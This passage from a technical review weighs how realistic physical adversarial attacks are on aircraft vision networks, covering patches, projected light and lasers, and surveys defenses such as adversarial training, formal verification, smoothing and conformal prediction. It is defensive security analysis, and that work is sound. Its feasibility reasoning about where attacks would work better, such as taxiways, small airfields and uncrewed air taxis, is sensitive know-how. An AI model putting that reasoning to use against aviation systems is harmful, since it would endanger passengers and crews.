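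A laser dot would not solve this problem for an approaching aircraft. With the LARD 2.0 camera settings, one pixel covers about a third of a meter across the runway at 280 m, and more along it. The dot in the earlier example produces 30,000 lux, but it would add less than 30 lux when averaged over even a square of that width. Daylight therefore makes surface projection an implausible way to mislead a runway or taxiway network.

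At night, the contrast calculation no longer rules out a projected attack. Geometry still makes the attack difficult because an airfield has no wall facing the camera. Light from a projector 2 m high meets pavement 50 m away at an angle of about two degrees, so the beam spreads over roughly 25 times the area it would cover on a wall, and a slight tilt of the projector moves the pattern a long way. The aircraft's own lights also brighten the pavement. Airport markings often contain glass beads that reflect this light back toward the aircraft, which a projected line would not do.

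A network for night landings may rely more on runway lights than on painted markings. Light from the lamps reaches the camera directly, so projecting extra light onto the pavement might have little effect on the network's estimate. The night results from streets and garages therefore do not apply directly to runways.

Light aimed into the lens needs no surface to project onto, but the distances are much greater than in the drone tests. With the same beam, the light reaching a camera 280 m away would be about 460 times weaker than at 13 m, the longest effective range against the Phantom. A narrower beam would recover some of this loss but would be harder to keep on a moving lens. The landing systems described earlier also estimate position from a single image, so the attack could not create a mismatch between two images. Glare and flare could still hide a runway corner or create a false feature.

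Dazzling pilots with lasers is a separate hazard from misleading a vision network. A laser shone into a cockpit impairs a pilot's sight regardless of the aircraft's software, and a beam that saturates a camera's sensor can blind the camera in a similar way. To mislead the network, an attacker must leave the image usable but cause the network to produce a wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues ruled out lasers for a sustained attack because they can damage the sensor. Reports of dazzled pilots show that people aim light at aircraft, but they are not evidence that a network would calculate a wrong position.

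No published study appears to have tested projected light against networks that detect runways, taxiways or aircraft. The survey by Chattopadhyay and colleagues lists eight light-based attacks, five on general image classifiers and three on road signs. It omits DoubleStar and AttrackZone, so it is incomplete and cannot rule out a test on an aircraft system.

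## How realistic the attack conditions are for full-size aircraft

The drones that researchers have misled in flight were all close to the pattern or lamp used, but a landing airliner may be kilometers from the runway when its vision system starts working. An attacker would have to know enough about the vision system's network to design a pattern, get onto the airfield to install it, and cause an error that lasts long enough to change the flight path before the crew intervenes.

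### What a camera can resolve on approach

Suppose an aircraft flies the usual 3-degree approach path at 70 m/s, with the example camera that resolves 0.01 degrees per pixel. An attacker has laid a pattern 10 m square on the runway, at the point the aircraft is heading for. From 3 km away, the pattern is about 19 pixels wide but only about one pixel tall, because the camera sees the ground at such a shallow angle that the pattern's 10 m length looks like half a meter (10 m × sin 3°).

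A single row of pixels can show colored bars side by side, but not a two-dimensional pattern. To appear 20 pixels tall from 3 km, the pattern would have to be 200 m long. Getting closer helps, but then little time is left. If L is the pattern's length along the runway, γ the approach angle, R the distance, α the angle per pixel in radians and v the speed, the pattern's height in pixels and the time left are

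n = L · sin γ / (R · α) and t = R / v.

The product of the pattern's height in pixels and the time left, L · sin γ / (α · v), does not depend on the distance. For the 10 m square it is about 43, so the square is one pixel tall with about 43 seconds left and ten pixels tall with about 4 seconds left. A longer pattern or a sharper camera raises the product. With the coarser LARD 2.0 camera, the square would be about three pixels wide and a sixth of a pixel tall at 3 km.

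Taxiing aircraft and small drones give an attacker much more to work with:

| Situation | Pattern | Size in the image | Time until the vehicle reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing, 3 km away | 10 m square, flat | 19 × 1 pixels | 43 s |
| Landing, 300 m away | 10 m square, flat | 190 × 10 pixels | 4 s |
| Taxiing at 5 m/s, 20 m away, camera 5 m up | 1 m square, flat | 280 × 64 pixels | 4 s |
| Drone 10 m away | 1 m square, facing the camera | 570 × 570 pixels | Depends on the drone |

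The umbrella patterns worked at up to 20 m, where a pattern 1 m across would still span nearly 290 pixels with this camera.

Standing the pattern upright would avoid the shallow viewing angle, but airports keep the ground around a runway clear of tall objects. Large, simple shapes are easier to make out from far away than fine patterns. The stripes at a runway's threshold are typically 1.8 m wide and at least 30 m long, so each one covers roughly three by three pixels at 3 km. Based on geometry alone, altered markings are a more plausible threat to a landing aircraft than a printed patch.

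### From digital patches to printed ones

Overhead images of cars provide the best evidence of how adversarial patches perform in the physical world. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, tried to hide cars from a YOLOv3 detector whose parameters they knew. They filmed a side street from a building at a height of 40 m and a car park from a drone at 60 m. They placed either a patch of about 1.2 by 0.8 m on the car's roof or three strips, each 3.2 m long and 0.2 m wide, on the ground around the car.

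They measured the detector's objectness score, its confidence that a box contains an object. The table shows how much of the normal score remained, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack:

| Scene and layout | Random pattern, digital | Optimized pattern, digital | Optimized pattern, printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side street, roof patch | 71% | 29% | 20–34% |
| Side street, strips | 78% | 19% | 43–75% |
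| Car park, roof patch | 49% | 12% | 21–75% |

On the side street, the roof patch worked about as well outdoors as on the computer. The strips were stronger digitally but much weaker when printed. In the car park, the result depended heavily on the car. If a car normally scores 0.9 and the detector's threshold is 0.5, a patch that leaves 21% of the score hides the car, but one that leaves 75% does not.

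Du and colleagues did not print a random pattern for comparison, so some of the effect they measured outdoors may come simply from covering part of the car. In the car park, a digitally inserted random patch halved the score, a larger reduction than the printed adversarial patch caused on the white car.

Woo and Eun-Kyu Lee repeated the digital part in 2026 and found the same order. The strips reduced the score by 86% and the roof patch by 73%. They suggest that the strips depend on their exact position relative to the car, and that small placement errors and changes of viewpoint disturb this position, while a roof patch moves with the car. Their outdoor scores come from Du and colleagues' measurements, so the finding that the order reverses outdoors rests on one set of trials, in which the strips surrounded only two cars, both parked in the sun.

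Coarse patterns survive distance better, but the new digital tests also show that making a pattern too coarse weakens the attack. Woo and Lee varied how strongly the optimization favored smooth patterns. With no smoothing, the strips reduced the score by 33%. Light smoothing increased the reduction to 81%, but heavy smoothing made the pattern almost a uniform color, and the reduction fell to 47%.

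These viewing conditions were also easier than those of a landing. From 60 m directly above, the roof patch would span about 114 by 80 pixels in the example camera. On a 3-degree approach, a pattern would have to be about 60 m wide and 800 m long to fill the same part of the image from 3 km away, and about 6 m wide and 80 m long from 300 m away.

### A complete failure in the desert

*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports a very different result. CSET (2022), a research center at Georgetown University, published the tests, which took place on a desert property in California. The researchers optimized patches against four versions of the Faster R-CNN detector. In digital tests, the larger patch reduced one version's average precision from 0.45 to zero, compared with 0.27 for a random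 patch of the same size.

The team then printed patches up to 1.2 m square, attached them to the roof of a Jeep or laid them along its route, and filmed from a drone, mostly at a height of about 120 m. The patches were meant to create false detections and suppress real ones nearby, but the researchers found no frame in which a patch worked as intended. Close-up phone photographs of the same prints did produce many false detections, and digital patches worked on the desert images, so the printing and the desert scenery were not enough to explain the failure.

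Scale is the most likely cause. The researchers had optimized one of the patches on satellite images, where it covered the equivalent of 48 m on each side, but the printed version was 1.2 m on each side, 40 times smaller. If the drone's camera had a 70-degree field of view, the print would have spanned only about 14 pixels from directly above, compared with at least 160 for the digital version. In a digital check, shrinking a patch to 89.5% of its size eliminated its effect.

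An attack on a landing aircraft would quickly run into the same problem. A pattern's apparent size changes by that factor in about five seconds when the aircraft is 3 km away, and in half a second at 300 m. Between those distances, it changes by that factor about 21 times. A patch as fragile as the one in the desert tests would work only briefly.

However, the desert patches were probably more fragile than they had to be. Hartnett and colleagues used expectation over transformation for only one of them. That patch did no better, but it allowed only for sizes from half to double the original, far short of a factor of 40. Du and colleagues varied the viewing conditions for every patch, matched the digital size to the printed one, and optimized on at least 500 photographs of each scene. Together, the two studies suggest that a printed patch can work when the attacker can prepare it with the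 right camera, place and distance, but can fail completely otherwise.

Hartnett and colleagues conclude that adversarial attacks do not seem to pose an immediate threat to safety-critical systems. They tested only one attack method at one site, which is too little evidence for that conclusion, and they acknowledge that other physical attacks might work. Still, their criticism of digital testing applies widely. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) also finds that many earlier studies tested patches mainly on a computer, even though changes in distance and angle make patches less effective. The physical tests in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* used only scaled-down scenes.

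### From a wrong detection to a wrong path

Even a patch that fools the network may have no effect on the vehicle. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested five pairings of a published stop-sign attack with a detector. They printed the altered signs, filmed them from 45 m down to 4 m, and measured how often each detector still found the sign. They then reproduced those detection rates in a driving simulator with tracking, planning and braking.

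The attacks hid the sign in about 45% of cases on average, and the best one did so in 71%. But the simulated car never ran a stop sign in ten runs at each of three speeds from 25 to 35 mph. At 30 mph, the car needs about 15 m to brake. One typical attack left the sign visible in 90% of frames between 15 and 20 m away, so the tracker had locked onto it by the time the car had to brake.

The 71% figure was misleading because it is an average over all distances, and the detector could not recognize even an unaltered stop sign from beyond 20 m. By the same calculation, it missed the unaltered sign 66% of the time, so almost all of the attack's apparent success came from the detector's short range.

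Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks around the car's braking distance and the sign's true size in the image, which raised the violation rate by about 70%. An attack can therefore do poorly on a whole vehicle simply because the attacker optimized for the wrong thing.

The number of consecutive frames an attack must fool also depends on what the attacker targets. In *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) studied a common type of tracker, which forgets an object only after losing it for about two seconds. At 30 frames per second, an attack that only hides the object has to succeed in 60 frames in a row, and even a 98% success rate per frame isn't enough. But if the attack also creates a false box slightly to one side, the tracker follows that box and assigns the object a false velocity. In tests on recorded driving videos, this took only two or three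 frames on average. The tracker's filtering, which protects against brief errors, can therefore prolong the effect of this kind of attack.

Memory has a similar effect in commercial cars. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested sign-hiding attacks on four car models. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. A likely reason is that these cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it. With this memory, an attack that hides a sign has to succeed every time the car might detect it, while one that creates a false sign has to succeed only once.

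If each of N chances to detect the sign fails independently with probability p, the two success rates are

p^N for hiding a sign and 1 − (1 − p)^N for creating a false one.

If an attack works 90% of the time and the system has ten chances to detect a sign, hiding the sign succeeds in only 35% of cases because the attack must work all ten times. A false sign succeeds in practically all cases because it has to be detected only once. These figures assume that errors are independent, but real errors often persist from frame to frame, which makes hiding easier than the 35% suggests. An aircraft system that kept the runway or an intruder in memory after a single detection would also be harder to attack by hiding real objects and easier to attack with false ones.

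Most combinations in the commercial tests failed, but some attacks worked every time against a particular car's recognition of a particular sign. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) also reports consistent success against one commercial system in real driving. A manufacturer therefore can't assume from the low average success rate that its own system will resist these attacks.

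A landing aircraft 300 m from the touchdown point is about 16 m above the ground and has 4.3 seconds left before touchdown. If a false position made it bank 10 degrees immediately and hold that bank, it would move about 16 m sideways in that time. It would still be over a runway 45 m wide, though heading toward the edge. In practice it would move less, because rolling into the bank takes time.

An error that began at 3 km would need to make the aircraft drift only about half a meter per second to put it at the runway's edge. But at that distance the 10 m pattern is one pixel tall, and the attack would have to keep working as the pattern grew tenfold in the image.

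There is less margin for error in height. The aircraft sinks at about 3.7 m/s, so if it relied on the camera alone, a height estimate 4 m too high would delay the flare, the final raising of the nose, by about a second. A pattern that works only in the last few seconds could still cause a hard landing.

### Access to the network and the airfield

*Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* reports patches that reduced average precision by up to 88% with knowledge of the target network and by up to 85% without it. Keeping the network secret may offer more protection than these figures suggest, because they are the best digital results and the tests on commercial cars show that attacks can lose much of their effect on an unfamiliar product.

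*A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reports that nearly all the attacks it reviewed were black-box, and cites this as evidence that attackers don't need inside knowledge of the system. These attacks show that black-box attacks are possible, but researchers tend to publish attacks that worked, so the review cannot show how often one would succeed against a new system.

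The attacker may also have partial knowledge of the defender's model. In the most practical scenario in *ARMOR*, the attacker starts from a public pre-trained model and collects images similar to the defender's. Many companies build on public models, and an attacker who guessed the right one would have a much better substitute than an unrelated network.

Access to the site is harder to work around. A pattern 10 m wide and 200 m long covers 2,000 m², and someone would have to install it on an active runway without controllers, crews or inspectors noticing. Projected light needs no installation, but daylight washes it out. A pattern beside the target might be easier to place, but in the car tests this layout was weaker outdoors than in digital tests. On a taxiway the pattern could be much smaller, so preventing an attack there depends more on the fence and regular inspections.

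### Simpler ways to interfere

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) proposes that researchers who study an attack for security reasons should describe at least one realistic situation in which it would matter. Hartnett and colleagues add that the attack should work at least as well as low-tech alternatives. For example, a sticker might hide a stop sign from a car, but an attacker could also cover the sign with a plastic sheet or knock it down.

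Airfields have similar alternatives:

| Interference | Knowledge of the network | Access to the airfield | Likely to be noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized pattern | Needed, unless the attack transfers | Needed | Yes, if large enough to affect a landing |
| Covered or repainted marking | Not needed | Needed | Often, but it may mislead people too |
| Moved or disabled lights | Not needed | Needed | Often, but it may mislead people too |
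| Jammed or falsified satellite signals | Not needed | Not needed | Jamming usually, falsified signals less reliably |

Ghazanfari and colleagues list adversarial patches alongside false satellite signals, false traffic broadcasts and impersonation of air traffic controllers. Radio attacks can work from outside the airport fence and affect many aircraft at once. Aircraft broadcast their positions without encryption, which makes false traffic broadcasts easier to produce.

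The main advantage of an optimized pattern is that the scene can still look normal to people. This matters when a pilot or inspector would notice a covered marking but ignore a stain. If nobody is watching, the attacker gains little by optimizing the pattern, because a crude change could mislead the network just as well. The TaxiNet tests only partly support this, since the side marking misled the network but the simulated tire mark had almost no effect.

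### The incident record

None of the research described so far, which runs to August 2026, reports a deliberate attack on the vision system of an aircraft in regular service. The attacks on commercial drones and cars were experiments by researchers. Attacks on aircraft in service may still have occurred, because research papers do not systematically record incidents.

The absence of reported attacks is also weak evidence of safety. No neural-network system for landing, taxiing or traffic detection is confirmed to have been certified, so attackers have had few targets. An attack might also go unrecognized. If a camera system lost the runway because of a pattern on the ground, the crew would probably continue by other means and report a faulty sensor.

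### Secrecy, inspection and pilots may not remain

Access and human supervision are obstacles for an attacker because of how airlines and airports operate today. A manufacturer's neural network can leak, and if it stays fixed after certification, one leak could expose a whole fleet for years. Small airfields have fewer staff and inspections than large airports. Airbus has tested automated taxiing, in which the crew would watch the pavement less closely and might eventually be absent.

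Electric air taxis could remove several obstacles to an attack. Ghazanfari and colleagues describe them as making frequent short flights between small landing sites in cities, possibly with a remote pilot or none. Air taxis would also lack the protection of a shallow approach angle. Seen from 100 m directly above, a pattern only 1 m square would span about 57 by 57 pixels in the example camera, enough to show detail. An air taxi descending at 3 m/s would take 33 seconds to reach it, which would give the attacker time.

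## What robustness training and mathematical guarantees achieve

A manufacturer can train a network to resist adversarial examples, or try to prove how much an attack could change the network's output. Training helps against attacks like those used in training but does not rule out others. A proof holds for every attack that changes the input by no more than a set amount, but for the aviation networks studied so far that amount has usually been tiny.

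### Adversarial training and its costs

Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that give the lowest average loss on the training images. Adversarial training replaces each image's loss with the highest loss an attacker could cause within the budget ε:

minimize over θ the average of max L(f_θ(x + δ), y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε.

The inner maximization is the same problem an attacker solves, and projected gradient descent usually solves it approximately. Each update of θ weakens the old attacks, so training has to keep computing new ones. Retraining TaxiNet on more varied weather, by contrast, used a fixed set of images.

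If each attack takes ten gradient steps, adversarial training needs ten extra passes through the network for every image, so it takes about eleven times as much computation as ordinary training. Accuracy on unaltered images usually falls too. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a classifier on small photographs of ten kinds of object. Adversarial training reduced its accuracy on unaltered images from 95.2% to 87.3%. When attacks changed the images by up to 8 brightness steps, the adversarially trained network still classified 45.8% correctly, while the ordinary network got almost none right.

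One explanation for the loss of accuracy is that the network learns to ignore faint details that are useful but easy to alter. This could matter more for landing than for photographs of cats and trucks, because a distant runway is a faint detail only a few pixels wide.

### An adversarially trained runway network

*Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection*, by Yi Li and colleagues at Lancaster University, tests adversarial training on the original LARD images. The team started with a 307-million-parameter network trained to find lanes in 35,000 road images, since lanes and runways look alike. They froze those parameters and trained about 7 million new ones.

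The training was federated, meaning that five simulated participants trained one central model without sharing their images. Each participant held 2,800 images and sent only parameter updates to the central model. They paired every image with an attacked copy and trained the network to produce similar internal features for both.

The test used 2,221 synthetic and 103 real images. The team attacked each image with seven digital methods, including the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent:

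| Model and test | Error, synthetic images | Error, real images |
|---|---|---|
| Full method, no attack | 19.5% | 26.3% |
| Full method, attacked | 21.4% | 29.0% |
| Without adversarial training, attacked | 43.9% | 48.5% |

Adversarial training roughly halved the error on attacked synthetic images. The paper does not report the error on unattacked images for the version trained without it, so the effect on ordinary accuracy is unknown.

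The percentages are hard to relate to a landing. Each is an average of the errors in six quantities: the distance along the approach, two path angles, and the aircraft's yaw, pitch and roll. The paper does not explain how it turns meters and degrees into percentages. The real LARD frames also came without the aircraft's position, so it is unclear what the team compared the network's estimates with.

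The evidence of robustness is weak for other reasons. Training and testing used the same attack algorithms, so the results do not show how the network would handle an unfamiliar one. The paper states no perturbation budget, and it averages results over all seven attacks, whereas a real attacker would choose the most effective one for each image. The team did not test patches or physical attacks.

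They also did not test an attacker who knew the defense and adapted to it. Such tests have often overturned claims of robustness. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine recently published defenses and defeated six completely and one partly. Many of these defenses had only made the gradient hard to compute, for example by adding randomness, so an attacker who worked around that could still find harmful images.

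The runway network has a random element of this kind. It rescales its internal values one way for clean images and another, partly random way for attacked images. The paper doesn't describe a step for choosing between them, and images from an aircraft's camera would not come labeled as clean or attacked.

### Passing an interval through a network

A proof has to cover every image within the budget, and there are far too many to test one by one. Interval bound propagation instead calculates the lowest and highest value that each part of the network could produce.

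Take a network with two pixel values as inputs, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4. It has two hidden units, each of which applies ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.9)

y = h₁ − h₂

The unaltered pixels give h₁ = 0.2, h₂ = 0.1 and y = 0.1. Suppose y must stay above −0.2 when an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.1. Then x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5, so h₁ lies between 0 and 0.4, and h₂ between 0 and 0.3. The lowest possible y appears to be 0 − 0.3 = −0.3, so the method cannot prove the requirement.

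Yet the requirement is true. To reach −0.3, the attacker would need x₁ to be 0.5, to make h₁ zero, and 0.7, to make h₂ as large as possible, at the same time. The interval method misses this conflict because it bounds h₁ and h₂ separately, even though both depend on the same pixel. With half the budget, the method bounds y between −0.1 and 0.3, and the proof succeeds.

A more exact method considers the cases where a ReLU is on and where it is off separately. Here x₁ − x₂ is never negative, so h₁ equals x₁ − x₂. If h₂ is off, y equals x₁ − x₂ and cannot fall below zero. If h₂ is on, y equals 0.9 − 2x₂ and cannot fall below −0.1. Both cases satisfy the requirement, which proves it for the full budget. But each additional ReLU that could be on or off may double the number of cases, so 30 of them could produce a billion cases.

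### Proofs for two Boeing networks

In *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues at Imperial College London and Boeing used Venus, a verifier that splits cases in this way, on two of Boeing's image networks. One is a classifier that distinguishes between people, vehicles and unfamiliar objects. It has roughly 100,000 neurons and takes color images of 255 by 255 pixels.

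*Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation* (Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues, 2023) examines a prototype landing network with 75 layers and about 2 million parameters. The network finds 16 points on the runway: the four corners and 12 points on the threshold and touchdown markings. A proof of robustness required all 16 detected points to move by less than one pixel.

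Each study tested 20 randomly chosen images per budget, with a time limit of two hours per image for the classifier and three for the landing network. The brightness steps below assume that pixel values run from 0 to 1:

| Network | Largest change | Brightness steps out of 255 | Proven | Disproved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object classifier | Noise, 0.0001 | 0.03 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Object classifier | Noise, 0.001 | 0.26 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
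| Object classifier | Noise, 0.01 | 2.6 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Runway keypoints | Noise, 0.00000001 | 0.000003 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Runway keypoints | Noise, 0.001 | 0.26 | 0 | 8 | 12 |
| Runway keypoints | Brightness, 0.0005 | 0.13 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Runway keypoints | Brightness, 0.05 | 13 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Runway keypoints | Contrast, 0.05 | Depends on the pixel | 18 | 2 | 0 |

The noise proofs for the landing network have almost no practical value, because they cover changes about 400,000 times smaller than an ordinary camera's smallest brightness step. The brightness proofs are more useful. Because all pixels change together, the verifier tracks one unknown instead of 12,544, and it returned a definite result for every image.

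Limiting the noise to small areas also made the images easier to verify. Venus proved all the images safe against changes of 0.01 within tiny neighborhoods around the keypoints, but none when the neighborhoods were 64 pixels across. The small-area result does not cover patches, because a patch can change a pixel by much more than 0.01, even from black to white.

The landing proofs use the network's answer on the unaltered image as their reference. If that answer is wrong, a successful proof shows only that the network will keep giving the same wrong answer. The network works on a gray image of 112 by 112 pixels, reduced from 4,000 by 3,096, so one pixel of movement corresponds to about 36 pixels across the original image. The strict requirement is therefore reasonable.

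Input size and network size both affect how hard verification is. The study of the object classifier also covered a small network that predicts collisions during landing from eight numbers, such as the positions and speeds of two vehicles. Venus decided every query about this network in less than a second.

A verifier can also identify the pixels a network relies on. *VERIX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) goes through an image one pixel at a time, checking whether changes within the budget to that pixel and those already found irrelevant could alter the output. If they could, the pixel becomes part of the explanation, along with an example of such a change. The paper applies this method to aircraft taxiing, where it could help show whether a network depends on the centerline or on something beside it.

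### From image errors to position

Landing requirements apply to the aircraft's position, which a vision system can estimate from keypoints in the image. *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024) starts from a limit on error in the final pose estimate and works out how far each keypoint may move without exceeding it. A standard verifier can then check whether each keypoint stays within its allowed range. The paper names runway detection as one application.

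Giving every keypoint its own limit makes the proof stricter than necessary. For example, if the runway's apparent width may change by two pixels, each side may move by only one. If both sides move three pixels to the right, the width stays the same, but the proof fails. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) addresses this by setting joint requirements for the keypoints.

The interval proof by Cohen and colleagues for runway boxes is too lenient. It accepts any overlap of at least 0.5, so a box half as wide as the runway could pass, even though it would double a distance estimate based on width.

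### Proofs that include the camera's geometry

Verification also requires a model of which image the camera would record from each aircraft position. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) expresses the camera's geometry as a network with fixed parameters and connects it to the landing controller. The combined network takes the aircraft's position as input and outputs the control command. Katz and colleagues did something similar for taxiing with a learned image generator. Deriving the images from geometry avoids learning errors, but the proof assumes that the real camera produces the images the formulas predict. The proof covers a range of positions, but not noise or a patch added by an attacker.

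Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, use such a geometric model to design the position estimator itself. Their network has four convolutional and three fully connected layers and takes black-and-white images of 640 by 480 pixels. They tested it on a grid of about 5.8 million camera positions and orientations, then added a margin for everything between the grid points. In simplified form, the bound is

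error ≤ m + s(G · N + 1) + N√k,

where m is the largest error on the grid and s is the grid spacing. G limits how fast the image changes as the camera moves, N limits how fast the estimate changes with the image, and k is the number of pixels that noise may flip. The flipped pixels can form a cluster, so in principle the bound also covers a small patch.

The runway target was a set of markings 0.3 m by 0.1 m, seen from 1.2 to 4 m away. The researchers published a position error bound of 2.03 m for every position in that region, about half the greatest viewing distance. If the longer side represented the width of a runway 45 m wide, the same bound would be about 300 m. The orientation bound is 31 degrees.

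Even these loose bounds are questionable. The researchers give N as about 0.40 and use it to calculate a margin in millimeters. Two black-and-white images of this size can differ in at most 307,200 pixels, whose square root is 554, so with N = 0.40 the estimated position could never vary by more than about 220 mm. The estimates must vary by more than that, because the test positions span 2.8 m in distance alone and the network's median error is only 128 mm. N must therefore apply to rescaled numbers, so the true margin could be much larger. The measured part, 1.96 m, does not depend on N, but it was tested only on a grid of positions and is not proven for the positions between them.

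The guarantee also assumes that the whole marking is in view and that nothing else resembling it remains in the image after filtering. It does not cover large obstructions or general changes in lighting. The network returned an estimate for every position tested. The best conventional solver failed on about 11% of them, but its median error on the rest was only 23 mm.

### Smoothing and guarantees against patches

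Randomized smoothing avoids analyzing the network's interior. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each, and takes the most common answer. If that answer has a probability p above one half and the noise has a standard deviation σ, no attack smaller than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the result. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. R limits the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes. An attack of size r shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and in the worst case lowers the probability of the original answer to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). This stays above one half as long as r is less than R.

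With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, R is 0.32. Spread evenly over the three million values of a 1,024 × 1,024 color image, that is less than a twentieth of a brightness step per value. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 exceeds R, so this guarantee does not cover a printed patch.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reports a classifier that labeled 49% of ImageNet test images correctly with a guarantee that no change to the pixels smaller than 0.5 in Euclidean (L2) norm would alter the label. The guarantee depends on a probability estimated by sampling the network's answers on randomly noised copies of the image, so it has a small chance of being wrong, and certifying one image can take tens of thousands of network runs.

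For a landing network that outputs coordinates, the median can replace the vote. If the attack's size is half of σ, the median position of a runway corner must stay between the 31st and 69th percentiles of the positions found in the noisy copies. This guarantee gives a range in pixels that a position calculation can use.

Guarantees against patches need a different argument, because a patch can change its pixels completely but covers only part of the image. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, have a classifier label many narrow bands of an image and count each label as a vote. Suppose the image has 1,024 columns and each band is 20 columns wide. A patch 50 columns wide can touch at most 50 + 20 − 1 = 69 bands. Switching all 69 votes from the leading answer to the runner-up would reduce the lead by 138, so if the lead is larger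 than that, no pattern on the patch can change the result.

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) covers parts of the image with masks and compares the resulting classifications. On standard photographs, it certified correct classification for 62.1% of images despite a square patch covering 2% of the image at any position. Accuracy without an attack was 83.9%.

These methods work because a partly covered photograph still shows much of its subject. A square patch covering 2% of a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image is about 145 pixels wide. With the LARD 2.0 camera settings, a 45 m wide runway appears narrower than the patch even from 280 m away, and from 3 km the patch could hide the whole runway. No classifier can detect a completely hidden runway, so a guarantee for landing would have to cover much smaller patches or allow the system to report that it has no answer.

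### Statistical coverage from conformal prediction

Conformal prediction adds a margin to a network's output so that the margin contains the true answer with a chosen probability. It needs n calibration images that the network did not train on. The designer measures the error on each and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. To fail in at most a share α of cases, the margin is the error at position

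k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, applied conformal prediction to two runway detectors from the YOLO family. The method uses a detector's errors on calibration images to decide how much to widen its predicted boxes. For example, with 999 images and α = 5%, the margin is the 950th smallest error. If that error is six pixels, boxes widened by six pixels on every side should contain at least 95% of runways.

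The method works with a network of any size and needs no analysis of its parameters. But the coverage is an average over images drawn from the same conditions as the calibration set, so a 95% margin could still fail on most hazy approaches if it succeeded on every clear one. Bougacha and colleagues limited LARD 2.0 to good weather, so a margin calibrated on it carries no guarantee in fog. The guarantee also doesn't cover attacks, because an attacker deliberately chooses images unlike those used for calibration.

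Very low failure rates also require very large calibration sets. If α is smaller than 1/(n + 1), k exceeds the number of images and the method cannot give a finite margin. A failure rate of one in ten million would require about ten million independent images, and successive frames from one approach are not independent.

### Whether pixel-based proofs are worth pursuing

In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) argue that it is. The ℓp norms are the usual ways to measure a change to an image, such as the largest change to any pixel. The researchers regard resistance to small pixel changes as a minimum requirement for a safety-critical network, since a network without it is unlikely to withstand stronger attacks. They also argue that proofs end the cycle in which every new defense invites a new attack, and that robustness may bring other benefits.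 In their view, accuracy and provable robustness need not conflict, so better training could reduce today's loss of accuracy.

One argument against these guarantees is that few attackers would limit themselves to small changes in each pixel. Someone who can alter every pixel already has access to the aircraft's image data and could replace the whole picture. Someone outside the aircraft would use a patch, paint or light, none of which stays within a small per-pixel limit. A manufacturer could spend years raising the change its system is proven to withstand from a quarter of a brightness step to two steps without making any of those attacks harder.

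The Boeing results support parts of both arguments. A proof that covers noise of only one hundred-millionth is almost no evidence of how the network would handle a real attack. But in the same analysis, a brightness change of about an eighth of a step moved a keypoint in two of 20 images, a weakness that ordinary testing could easily miss. Some of these cases may be near ties between neighboring pixels, which a designer could fix by averaging over several pixels in the network's output instead of choosing the brightest one. Brightness and contrast also vary on every approach, even without an attacker, and they involve few enough unknowns for today's verifiers to handle. For a landing network, extending the proofs for brightness and contrast would be more useful than proving robustness to larger amounts of arbitrary noise.

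## What sensor fusion and plausibility checks achieve

A network that nobody can prove correct may still be safe to use if other equipment detects its mistakes. Most aircraft also have satellite navigation, instruments that measure height, and inertial sensors that measure acceleration and rotation. Sensor fusion combines data from these sources with the network's output into one estimate. A plausibility check rejects a network output that disagrees too much with the other sources or with known facts, such as the runway's dimensions.

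### Comparing the camera with a prediction

The navigation computer predicts the aircraft's position by taking its last estimate and adding the motion that the inertial sensors have measured since. It then subtracts this prediction p from the position v reported by the vision system. The difference, called the residual, means little until the computer divides it by its normal spread:

d = (v − p) / s, with s = √(σᵥ² + σₚ²),

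where σᵥ and σₚ are the standard deviations of the vision estimate and the prediction.

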